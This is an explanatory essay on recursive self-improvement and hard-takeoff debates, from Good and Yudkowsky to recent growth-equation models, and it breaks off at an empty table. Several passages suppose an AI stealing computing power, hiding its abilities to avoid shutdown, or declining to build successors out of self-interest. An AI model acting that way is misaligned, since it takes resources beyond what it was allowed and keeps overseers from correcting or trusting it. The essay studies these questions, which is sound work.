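# Recursive self-improvement and hard takeoff: could AI improve faster than people can respond, and must safe self-modification come first?

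## What self-improvement and takeoff mean

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system helps to build a better AI system, which is then better at building the next. The statistician I. J. Good published the idea in the 1960s, and it remained a thought experiment for decades. It is now a practical matter because AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that develop them. People disagree about whether such a loop could take AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone could intervene. They also disagree about whether safe self-modification must come first. It may be easy to change an AI system but hard to change it safely. If so, the search for safe methods might limit how fast AI improves, or people might insist that it should.

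### The parts of an AI system

The core of a modern AI system is a *model*, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. How it does this depends on its *weights*, billions of numbers set by *training* rather than by hand. A training program has the model attempt a task, such as predicting the next word of a text, scores the attempt, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The long first stage is called pretraining. Shorter later stages, called post-training or fine-tuning, shape the model for particular work.

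A model on its own produces output only when prompted. The *scaffold*, which many engineers call a harness, is the ordinary software around the model that gives it instructions, memory and tools, such as the ability to run code. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 recent papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use the word *agent* only for a model and scaffold working together in a loop, which acts, observes the result and acts again until it meets a stopping condition. They also point out that a system can only improve by some standard, so every method of self-improvement needs an *evaluator*, such as a set of software tests or a human judge, to rank versions.

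*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its maker wants. It is a separate problem from making the system capable, because training selects for high scores, and a system can score well for reasons its maker never intended. An AI system's *overseers* are the developers, auditors and governments that can inspect, correct or stop it. Their *safety tools* are methods for checking that a changed system still has the intended goals and limits. These include proofs, tests, monitoring, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and the ability to roll back to an earlier version.

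### Good's ultraintelligent machine

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, "however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design machines better than itself. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

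He said the conclusion holds only if the machine is "docile enough" to explain to people how to control it. Many later writers drop this condition when they quote him, but Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which The Decoder has reprinted, gives the full sentence.

Good's passage describes one step, from a machine that people built to a better one. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) examines the argument and explains how one step becomes a series. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than any human. It is then better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people could have designed. Since people designed the first machine, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to the machine that results. Chalmers names three levels of intelligence. "AI"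 is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers points out that the reasoning yields a series only "if every machine in turn does what it is capable of", and a machine might have the ability but not the motivation or the opportunity. The reasoning also doesn't establish how fast the series would run. Chalmers allows decades for the step from AI+ to AI++, thinks years would be a reasonable guess, and notes that some people would say days. Good had a fast process in mind. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he used "explosive" to mean far faster than anything that had ever happened in any science. But a reader could accept the whole 1965 argument and still expect a transition slow enough for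 several elections and much new legislation.

### Four kinds of change

How quickly one machine could follow another depends on what has to change at each step. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time taken by one cycle of self-improvement the *generation time*, a term he borrows from the study of populations and epidemics. His examples range from seconds to decades.

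Rewriting the scaffold is the quickest change. An engineer or an agent edits the instructions, memory or tools and leaves the model alone. Ord puts the time for this kind of loop at seconds, though finding out whether an edit helped can take much longer. Both people and agents do this work today, since a scaffold is text and code that an agent can edit like any other file. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that scaffold changes are typically easier to reverse than changes to the model. But the gains are probably modest. Ord doubts that an agent would get very far by repeatedly redesigning its own scaffold while the model inside it stayed the same.

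Retraining changes the model itself by adjusting its weights, often using data or scores that a model generated. Ren and colleagues call this route slower and more lasting, because the model carries the improvement into many tasks. Some experimental methods adjust the weights within a single session of use. Retraining a large commercial model more plausibly takes days or weeks, but solid public numbers are scarce, and Ord suggests that governments require leading companies to report them. Company researchers set up this training, and agents do a growing share of the work. A few research prototypes change both the model and its scaffold. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that edits its scaffold until the gains level off and then updates its weights. Most of the earlier scaffold-editing systems it reviews kept the model fixed.

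Building a successor means training a new model, usually with a revised design and fresh data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a training run can currently take three months or more, and the research beforehand and the testing afterwards add to that. People and AI systems share the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, writes most of the code and runs experiments well once someone has specified them, while people are still better at judging which problems matter and which results to trust.

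Improving the hardware takes longest. A better chip takes years to manufacture and install in data centres, and Ord allows decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on today's chips. Chip designers, equipment makers and construction crews do most of this work, and AI cannot speed up construction the way it can speed up programming. Much of the recent debate therefore concerns a *software intelligence explosion*, in which all the acceleration comes from better algorithms, data and code running on the chips companies already have.

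*Self-modification* covers the software changes on this list: a system's edits to its own scaffold or weights, and its building of a replacement. The loops also nest, so a scaffold edit that takes a minute may speed up the experiments behind a successor that takes half a year to build, but it does not reduce the build time to a minute.

### A program that rewrites itself, and a company that automates its research

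The phrase "self-improvement" suggests a program that rewrites its own source code. Programs roughly like this have existed for a long time. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, which stored its problem-solving rules in a form it could edit, and generated, altered and tested new ones. Ren and colleagues note that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive rules. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", later imagined a "seed AI" that would not need such a helper. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) argued over how suddenly such an AI might take off.

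At AI companies, many copies of a model write code, run experiments and review one another's work to produce the next model, while human researchers direct and judge them. No single program rewrites itself. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the defining feature of recursive self-improvement is that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. If an AI wrote every line of code for a new model that was better at translation but no better at AI research, that would not count as recursive self-improvement.

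Current debate is mostly about companies using AI to automate AI research and development. Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, write about this automation, and Scientific American similarly reported Anthropic's essay as being about AI systems that design and build their successors. But people use "recursive self-improvement" in wider and narrower senses, which causes a fair amount of misunderstanding. Ord applies the term to everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes loops of improvement that die out. Recursive self-improvement in that sense is already under way. Anthropic keeps the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet".

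Chen and colleagues place cases between those ends according to who checks each improvement. In the first group, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal selects the changes, while people audit the results and control what goes into use. In the third, the system generates, approves and applies its changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers in their survey belong to the second group. The survey covers only published research, as they acknowledge, and the most advanced work goes on inside companies.

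In the sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. A program that depends on a person to spot its dead ends is not improving by itself. If the "self" is instead the whole company, including its staff, the question becomes how many human judgements the company can lose and still keep improving.

### Two clocks

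Chan and colleagues define an *intelligence explosion* as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. This definition compares future progress with past progress. *Hard takeoff* is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman ability that happens too fast for overseers to notice, decide and act between steps. It therefore depends on the time between improvements relative to the time overseers need to respond.

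Suppose, for illustration, that auditors need two weeks to test a new system and the people in charge need another week to decide what to do. If a developer produces a new system every three months, the people in charge can halt the process more than two months before the next one is due. If the developer produces one every week, three newer generations will exist by the time they decide, and the test results they rely on will be for an obsolete system.

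The size of each step also matters. Even with three months between systems, people would have little chance to respond if a single generation covered most of the distance from human-level to far superhuman, because most of the change would happen in one step. Ord similarly warns that larger jumps per release would deprive society of the chance to learn from the ill effects of intermediate systems. By contrast, people could keep up with a scaffold that rewrites itself every few seconds but gains almost nothing each time.

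Overseers can be slow to notice a takeoff, agree on a response and act. Outsiders have trouble noticing because companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either do not cover that use adequately or do not specify what companies must report. Anthropic observes that rival companies would have to agree on what triggers a joint pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. Acting can take even longer. Legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, according to Chan and colleagues, whereas an engineer with the right permissions can stop a training run in minutes. A company could therefore be able to manage its own takeoff while the government struggles to regulate it.

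The speed of AI improvement and the speed of human response can both change. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their responses in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, so that much of the deciding is done before self-improvement speeds up. Developers can also link the two speeds by requiring people to review code. Anthropic reports that this review has become a bottleneck now that its models write so much of its code. As long as a company requires it, the time its staff need to read code slows self-improvement. Dropping the requirement would speed up AI development but also weaken oversight.

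### Two readings of "safety tools must come first"

If AI might improve faster than its overseers can respond, it matters a great deal whether safe methods of self-modification have to exist before self-improvement can go far. People who say these methods must come first may mean either of two things.

They may be predicting that AIs will not, or cannot, improve themselves very far until they can do it safely. "Will not" is a claim about motives. Good remarked in the 1962 essay that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one. His remedy was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. That works only if the machine regards the enlarged version as still itself, which is far from obvious when the change affects its goals. The legal scholar Peter Salib has since argued that AIs would have much the same reasons as people to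 fear their improved successors.

The claim that AI cannot keep improving itself without safe self-modification is a claim about engineering. It holds that changes nobody can check properly will end up breaking the system. Chen and colleagues partly support this, finding that training on a model's own output works where answers can be checked, as in mathematics and code, and degrades elsewhere. But testing whether a new model writes better code reveals little about its goals. A lack of safety tools would stop self-improvement only if unsafe changes also made the system worse at its work, and they might not.

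The other meaning is a rule that people should not allow AI systems to improve themselves, or at least not beyond some point, until the tools exist to check the result. Ord lists restrictions that laws, industry standards or company policies could impose, such as enforced pauses at set levels of capability and monthly limits on capability gains. Anthropic wants the world to have the option to slow down or pause so that alignment research can catch up.

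Chalmers drew a similar distinction in 2010, when he listed "disinclination" and "active prevention" among the things that could prevent an intelligence explosion. Disinclination covers an AI that declines to build its successor, and active prevention covers a government that forbids it to do so. The government may have to forbid it because the AI, or the company running it, is inclined to go ahead.

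The prediction that safe self-modification will come first could be right even if a rule requiring it would be a mistake. If AIs reliably refused to build successors they could not vouch for, and wanted what their makers wanted, self-improvement would not proceed until safety tools existed, even without a law. A ban would then be an added burden, and if only careful developers obeyed it, the least cautious could take the lead. Anthropic has this worry about slowdowns that rivals do not join. If AI systems instead turn out to be able and willing to improve themselves without checking what they are turning into, the prediction would be wrong, but the case for the rule would be stronger.

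Both can also be true at once, because "safe" may mean different things to an AI and its overseers. An AI that waits until it can guarantee that its successor will share its goals has solved *successor alignment*, the problem of making a new system pursue the goals of the AI that built it. But if that AI's own goals differ from those its developers intended, the guarantee passes the error on to a more capable system.

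## The argument for a hard takeoff and its assumptions

Good asserted that an intelligence explosion would follow the first ultraintelligent machine, and Chalmers showed how one improvement could lead to a series of them. Neither explained why the series would run too fast for people to intervene. Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to explain this in an argument he developed between the late 1990s and 2013, mostly on mailing lists and blogs. Much of the later writing on hard takeoff defends, repairs or attacks his argument.

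### Seed AI

In a mailing-list message from late 1999, Yudkowsky defined a *seed AI* as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its architecture. It redesigns itself, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again. He expected this to continue until the AI reached the limits of its hardware or became smart enough to build nanotechnology, machines that assemble things molecule by molecule. *The Plan to Singularity*, another early document, adds that a seed AI would start out less intelligent than a human.

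Good's argument began with a machine that surpasses every human at everything. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls such a machine sufficient for an intelligence explosion but far more than necessary. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight. A program might be a worse designer than a human programmer and still succeed by trying many more changes. It could also use each success immediately in its next search, whereas natural selection could not use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to plan the next mutation. He admits that nobody knows how capable the program would have to be. He gives much less than even odds that the next AI to beat all earlier combinations of intelligence and search would set off an explosion, but much higher odds that such an AI eventually would.

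The rule that safety must come first is about as old as the detailed argument for takeoff. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the design features that a benevolent AI would need. *Milestones for GISAI*, a mailing-list posting from August 2001, said that the design for "Friendliness", as this circle called benevolence, had to be structurally complete before the AI began rewriting itself in machine code. In February 2002 Yudkowsky guessed that Friendliness would take only 10% of the effort of building a seed AI, with general intelligence taking 80% and self-improvement the remaining 10%.

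Programs that improve programs are common, but they usually stall. An optimising compiler, for example, rewrites code to make it run faster, and a programmer can run the compiler on itself. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) suggests that the first pass might gain 20%, the second 3%, and later passes nothing. The compiler becomes faster, but it gains no new ways to optimise code. EURISKO stalled for a similar reason. Its rules improved some of its other rules, but not enough to keep the process going.

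### Why Yudkowsky expected a stall or an explosion

Yudkowsky's first reason for thinking that a stronger AI would not stall comes from the evolution of brains. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as we might expect if better brains had become sharply harder for evolution to find. Human brains are also only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in ability to better "algorithms", the way the brain processes information.

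Then, over human history, brains stayed roughly the same while people accumulated knowledge. Because knowledge helps people find more knowledge, technology and output grew roughly exponentially. But people could not use what they gained from agriculture or science to make their brains faster. In two blog posts from early December 2008, *Recursive Self-Improvement* and *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI could use what it learned about designing minds to improve its own mind, which was doing the designing. He compared this to using the interest on a bond to buy more bonds, which produces compound growth, whereas an investor who spends the interest receives the same amount every year.

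Yudkowsky thought that a somewhat faster version of today's progress was the least likely outcome of recursive self-improvement. Suppose each round of improvement makes possible another round *k* times as large. If *k* is 0.9, the gain fifty rounds later is about half a percent of the first gain, and the process has nearly stopped. If *k* is 1.1, the gain is about 117 times the first. The gain stays within a factor of two of the first only if *k* averages between about 0.986 and 1.014. Yudkowsky called this narrow range the "soft takeoff keyhole". Progress would stay within it only if the difficulty of further improvement rose at almost exactly the rate needed to cancel the AI's growing ability.

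The letter *k* comes from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to. Yudkowsky describes the first human-made critical reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. Its *k* was 1.0006, and its output doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. Without this delay, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*. So *k* determines whether a reaction grows, but the speed also depends on the time between generations. An AI with a *k* of 1.1 that needs six months for each round of self-improvement would take 25 years to complete fifty rounds.

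Readers of *Hard Takeoff* noticed a weakness in the keyhole argument. One pointed out that the post's compound-interest equation works for any growth rate, so it doesn't separate fast growth from slow. Another asked how Yudkowsky could call a moderate outcome unlikely when he also said that nobody could calculate the path of a takeoff. He replied that one can estimate the size of a target without knowing exactly where a projectile will land. The speeds that people can manage are a small part of all possible speeds, so an AI would probably be too slow to matter or too fast to follow.

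That reply works only if the possible speeds are spread fairly evenly, which Yudkowsky did not show. It also assumes that the AI improves alone. But people start the process at a human pace and can supply what the AI lacks, so the first years of self-improvement are likely to fall within the range of speeds he considered improbable. The keyhole argument better supports the claim that a moderate pace might not last than the claim that it won't occur.

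*Hard Takeoff* also lists reasons to expect sudden jumps. An AI that needs fifty years to carry out its planned improvements might rent or steal ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if that made it only ten times faster, the work would take five years, and each later improvement would apply to all the new hardware. Computer chips operate millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a discovery about how to use existing chips for thinking could have a very large effect at once. Yudkowsky expected the main jump to come when an AI could do AI theory, which he described as being able to rewrite a standard AI textbook.

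Yudkowsky's estimates of takeoff speed became less definite. In 2008 he meant a takeoff lasting weeks or hours. In 2013 he wrote that the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might be anywhere from seconds to years. At the slow end, governments would have time to act.

### Six assumptions

The argument depends on six assumptions, each of which could turn out to be false.

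1. AI can do all the research that matters. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, and it takes them as long as before, progress can be at most ten times faster no matter how quick the AI is. The assumption is false if some necessary task, such as deciding which ideas deserve a large training run, stays with people long after AI has taken over the rest.

2. Returns do not fall too fast. Later improvements can be harder to find, as long as each one adds enough research ability to make up for the extra difficulty. It would count heavily against this assumption if a growing population of AI researchers, with plenty of computing power to test their ideas, made slower and slower progress. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* suggests watching whether progress continues only because spending on research keeps growing exponentially.

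3. No slow step limits the loop. Yudkowsky supposes that an AI can make large gains with computing power that it already has or can quickly rent, without waiting for new chip factories. If research labour became abundant and progress still depended on chip deliveries or the length of training runs, this would be false.

4. Overseers do not speed up equally. Auditors can use AI too. If they could test each new system and reach a decision before the next one arrived, even as the interval shrank, this assumption would fail.

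5. The AI or its makers choose to continue. Yudkowsky argues that more intelligence helps with almost any goal, so most AIs would want it. A single AI that declined to improve itself would not refute this, and neither would a single company that stopped, since another project could carry on. Every project able to continue would have to hold back.

6. Changes do not break the system or its goals. The assumption is false if unchecked changes make a system worse at research within a few rounds, or if its successors drift away from its aims.

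An intelligence explosion could happen without the fourth assumption, but overseers would keep up, so it would not be a hard takeoff. A change in an AI's goals might not slow its improvement.

Yudkowsky's 2013 report concentrates on returns and delays. It deliberately leaves out the possibility that effective monitoring stops the process or that the AI prefers to go slowly, because he wanted to know how fast an AI could improve if it tried to go as fast as possible and nobody interfered. If even that speed were low, he reasoned, there would be little point in designing an AI that waits for its programmers to verify each step. The report therefore estimates a maximum speed, though people often read it as a forecast.

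### Hanson on small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson thought Yudkowsky overrated what a single project could do alone. In the 2008 exchange that he and Yudkowsky collected, Hanson imagined UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what could convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

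Hanson's closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its inventions had not made it radically more productive, even at inventing. Hanson doubted that visiting the future to see modern tools would have helped the team much, because most tools need thousands of small insights to work well, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

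Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, because better software helped the team work but did not change the brains designing the next version. Hanson replied that one can always describe a new technology as an exception, and that theories about unfamiliar things should first work on familiar ones. He preferred to extrapolate from earlier times when growth sped up, at the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry.

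According to Yudkowsky, Hanson extrapolated that the next era's economy would double every week to every month, and his main scenario involved software copies of human brains, which could let people expand the skilled workforce almost at will. Government by committee could not keep up with that pace either. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project would leave all the others behind.

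Yudkowsky had two objections to Hanson's method of extrapolating from history. The first was that people choose different histories to extrapolate from. Hanson picked farming and industry, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil picked Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. The second, more fundamental objection was that a trend may not survive a change in the conditions under which it was measured. The economist Robert Lucas made this point about the relationship between inflation and unemployment, which shifted once the central bank tried to exploit it. Human brains of roughly constant ability produced all the growth in Hanson's economic data, so the data may be a poor guide to researchers who can improve their own ability.

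The evidence is mixed on whether one project would pull ahead. Yudkowsky agreed that knowledge spreads between countries, which lets poorer economies catch up, but noted that hominids left chimpanzees behind because no genes passed between them. In 2013 he still expected one AI to take the lead, partly because AI designs were so varied that one project could not easily use another's discoveries. The leading models have since converged on one broad design, as Hanson's side would have predicted, though the leading companies keep much of their best work secret, as Yudkowsky expected.

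### Christiano on gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for gradual progress in 2018. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) summarizes his position as a prediction that world economic output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano reasons that a slightly worse version of any impressive technology usually comes first and is already useful. AI that is mediocre at self-improvement should therefore arrive before AI that is great at it, and will already be speeding up progress when the better AI arrives.

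This seems right about AI research, where people have good reason to use a mediocre assistant as soon as it saves them time. It also makes it less plausible that an isolated program would suddenly become very capable. But gradual growth can still be very fast. If the economy doubled in four years and then again in one, overseers would be under great strain. Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

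Yudkowsky mostly replies that economic output could look ordinary until very late, even if the underlying progress were smooth. Regulation could keep useful AI out of the economy, as it has slowed self-driving cars, without slowing research inside a laboratory. An AI that expected people to shut it down might also hide its abilities.

Yudkowsky also denied that the takeoff would be smooth. He argued that there was no slightly worse atomic bomb that destroyed a slightly smaller city, and that the changes separating humans from chimpanzees suddenly made mathematics, engineering and everything else possible. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so it left easy gains untouched. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products for years before it remembers to hire salespeople. AI companies are looking for useful abilities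 and would be unlikely to overlook easy gains for so long. Alexander, who reports both sides, came away thinking the chimpanzee comparison should not carry much weight. Yudkowsky's main argument concerns feedback and does not depend on the comparison, but without it he loses his best example of a sudden jump.

The amount of warning matters more here than how smoothly AI improves. One commenter on *Hard Takeoff* remarked that if an intelligence explosion must wait until an AI can rewrite a textbook, people may have years or decades of notice. That notice would help only if people recognised it and acted on it.

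### Chollet on environments, Thorstad on growth

The AI researcher François Chollet raised a different objection in 2017. He argued that intelligence is always an ability to cope with particular circumstances, and that what a person can do depends on language, tools, schooling and other people as well as on their brain. No individual has ever designed a mind better than their own, and if people manage it, a whole civilisation will have done the work. He concluded that improving the brain alone would soon run into limits set by its surroundings.

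Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees is more useful here. He observes that no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual work, and that chimpanzees raised among people do not become engineers. Brains clearly matter, even if they are not enough on their own. An AI at a large company would also have the company's code, records, computers and staff.

Part of Chollet's objection still holds, because AI research depends on experiments that take time. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* complained that Yudkowsky seemed to expect an AI to sit in a cellar and think its way to a theory of everything, when it would have to test its hypotheses. AI researchers can test ideas unusually quickly because their experiments run on computers. But the larger experiments occupy thousands of scarce chips for weeks, and a more intelligent researcher would still have to wait for the results.

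The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that believers in an intelligence explosion haven't justified the kind of growth they assume. Good ideas tend to become harder to find, one neglected bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and sustained acceleration is rare enough to need strong evidence. Thorstad finds the arguments for such acceleration from Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom too weak.

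Chalmers's argument needs an extra premise, which he calls the *proportionality thesis*: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without that premise, each gain in intelligence may be smaller than the last. J. S. Hall similarly argues that even if people can build an AI as intelligent as themselves, and that AI can build its equal, it does not follow that either can improve without limit.

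*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* uses a factory to illustrate the problem. A company that spends $10 million a year on production pays $5 million for research that makes production 3% more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the company needs more than sixteen years to recover the cost of the research. It can put the profits into more research, but returns this slow will never produce a hard takeoff.

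Yudkowsky considers the possibility that returns are too low, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle". In that scenario, each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, and millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one would. His main evidence against it is the record of human evolution. He adds that human thinking is so obviously flawed that there must be room for improvement, and that there's no known reason for improvement to become much harder just above the human level.

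These are reasonable grounds for doubting that AI will stop at human level, but weak grounds for a claim about how fast it will improve. The evolutionary record covers one lineage, and Yudkowsky concedes that selection for intelligence was probably increasing as hominids evolved, which would hide some of the growing difficulty of further gains. He also says that we can infer very little about the rate of return from brain sizes. Thorstad is right that the conceptual argument leaves this assumption unsupported. But to show that a fizzle is likely, sceptics also need evidence about how quickly returns fall.

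### From source code to trained networks

Max Daniel, a researcher who has written about AI takeoff, questions whether an AI would have an advantage over people in changing itself. People can edit programs in a way they can't edit brains, but he thinks this comparison is misleading. The programs people edit easily are much simpler than the people editing them, and programmers have spent decades creating languages that make code readable. An AI capable of AI research would be trying to edit something about as complicated as itself, and might find its own thinking as hard to follow as people find theirs.

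Daniel was not sure that anyone had relied on the comparison, but Yudkowsky came close. In a footnote to the 2013 report, he writes that deliberately designed, computer-based minds seem easier to improve than brains, which he likens to masses of "undocumented spaghetti code". Yampolskiy also lists the ease of editing source code among the advantages AI would have over human programmers.

The best answer to Daniel is that an AI could make progress without understanding itself. It could copy itself, try a different change on each copy, and keep the one that performed best. It could also adjust the settings of a training program and see the result in weeks, whereas an experiment on human upbringing takes about twenty years. Daniel accepted that copying and speed matter. But an AI that improves by trial and error may have little idea what else it has changed.

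The objection became more important as the technology changed. Yudkowsky's seed AI was a program that people would write, and the AI could look up what its parts were for. Nobody can read a modern model's weights as a programmer reads code. A reader commenting on *Hard Takeoff* in 2008 saw this difficulty, and predicted that a working AI's code would be small and already well optimised, while its mind would consist of a vast number of learned connections. The AI might be unable to reorganise those connections, but it could still build a better AI.

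The argument now is roughly that AI systems can improve the next model by reading and editing the code and data that go into it, even if they cannot read its weights. This loop is much slower than a program rewriting itself in memory, and every round uses a lot of computing power. The assumption that no slow step will hold up the loop is therefore harder to defend than it was for seed AI. AI can help with this work long before it can do all of it, so people have been able to observe a partial version of the loop.

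Other parts of the original argument have held up better. The ability to do AI theory is still a plausible turning point, and an AI could reach it without understanding its own weights. The sudden gain in resources also has a modern counterpart, because a company can run many copies of a model as soon as it has trained one. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* estimates very roughly that a leading company could run 140,000 human-level AI researchers at once, with the working capacity of about a million people. It argues that this probably wouldn't cause an explosion, because the researchers would have far more ideas than they could test on the available chips. When the essay was written, AI did little more than routine coding. AI has since taken on much more of the work, but the shortage of computing power for experiments remains a serious objection.

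A trained model could become dangerous through ordinary training by people before it was any good at improving AI, unlike the AI in the seed AI story, which became dangerous by improving itself. Slow self-improvement would therefore not be enough to make AI safe.

They also make it harder to keep an AI's goals the same. A seed AI could, in principle, improve the rest of its code without changing the part that held its goals, but a new training run has no such part to preserve. Another commenter on *Hard Takeoff* observed that an AI that can write a better AI can do so whether or not it regards the result as itself, but may have more trouble giving the new system the same goals if it starts from scratch.

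## Growth models: when a feedback loop speeds up

Yudkowsky's argument requires that returns not fall too fast, but his *k* only restates that requirement as a number. Whether a loop speeds up depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one and how much harder the next one is to find. Economists weigh these two effects in an equation they developed to explain the growth of technology, and several recent models of recursive self-improvement start from that equation.

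### One equation, three kinds of growth

Let *A* stand for how good AI software is. If better AI speeds up AI research, the rate at which *A* rises depends on *A* itself:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here dA/dt is the amount *A* gains per year, *k* is a constant (unrelated to Yudkowsky's *k*) that sets the starting speed, and the growth exponent *p* determines the shape of the curve.

If *p* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the yearly gain, so *A* grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If *p* is less than 1, the percentage falls as *A* rises, and each doubling takes longer than the last. If *p* is greater than 1, the percentage rises and each doubling takes less time. The doubling times then shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total, and the formula gives an infinite *A* on a definite date, which mathematicians call a *singularity*.

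Surprisingly weak assumptions can produce a singularity. The roboticist Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, modelled computers that produce the knowledge needed to build faster computers. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, which gives a singularity. He thought this too optimistic, since new discoveries often make old ones obsolete, so he tried weaker assumptions. Growth slowed to an exponential only when speed rose in simple proportion to knowledge. When he assumed that knowledge also increased the number of computers in the same proportion, the singularity returned.

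A follow-up, Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), shows that any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, but that it comes later the closer the exponent is to 1. If *A* starts out doubling every year, the singularity comes after about seven years with an exponent of 1.2 and after 144 years with an exponent of 1.01, so an exponent above 1 does not guarantee a fast takeoff.

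### Where the exponent comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed this equation for research:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

*L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The other two symbols represent two reasons why extra research effort has diminishing returns.

λ (lambda) measures duplicated effort and is at most 1. Researchers who work at the same time repeat one another's work and have to coordinate, so twice as many of them make less than twice the progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the workforce raises the rate of progress by about 52%.

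β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the workforce stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls by about 24% each time *A* doubles. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicate text from training data. Nobody can make that discovery a second time.

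With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent in Jones's equation is 1 − β. This is less than 1, so progress slows down. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to a continuing rise in the number of researchers.

AI could remove the need for a growing human population, because better software supplies more research labour. Chan and colleagues describe the loop in these terms, as a workforce that builds better AI and thereby enlarges itself. Suppose that AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much work, so the amount of labour is the computing power *C* multiplied by *A*. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

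dA/dt = δC^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the number of chips stays the same, everything except the last factor is constant. This is the first equation again, with

p = 1 + λ − β

Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra labour from better software more than makes up for the growing difficulty of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats this as two feedback loops whose strengths add up. In one, *A* affects its own growth directly, with strength 1 − β. In the other, it does so through AI labour, with strength λ in this simple case. Neither loop is stronger than 1 alone, but their combined strength exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β.

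Ord writes *r* for the exponent *p*, but most other authors use *r* for the ratio λ/β, the *returns to research effort*, which is roughly the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Both quantities cross 1 when λ equals β, but they are not interchangeable. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2. If λ and β are both half as large, the ratio is still 1.5 but the exponent is 1.1, and the singularity takes twice as long to arrive. The ratio alone is therefore enough to estimate whether progress will accelerate, but not how sharply.

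### A worked example

Suppose *A* starts at 1 and begins by growing at a rate of one doubling a year, which makes *k* about 0.693. When *p* is not 1, the solution of the equation is

A(t) = [1 − (p − 1)kt]^(−1/(p − 1))

With λ fixed at 0.6, three values of β give three very different futures:

| Years from the start | β = 0.8 (p = 0.8) | β = 0.6 (p = 1) | β = 0.4 (p = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
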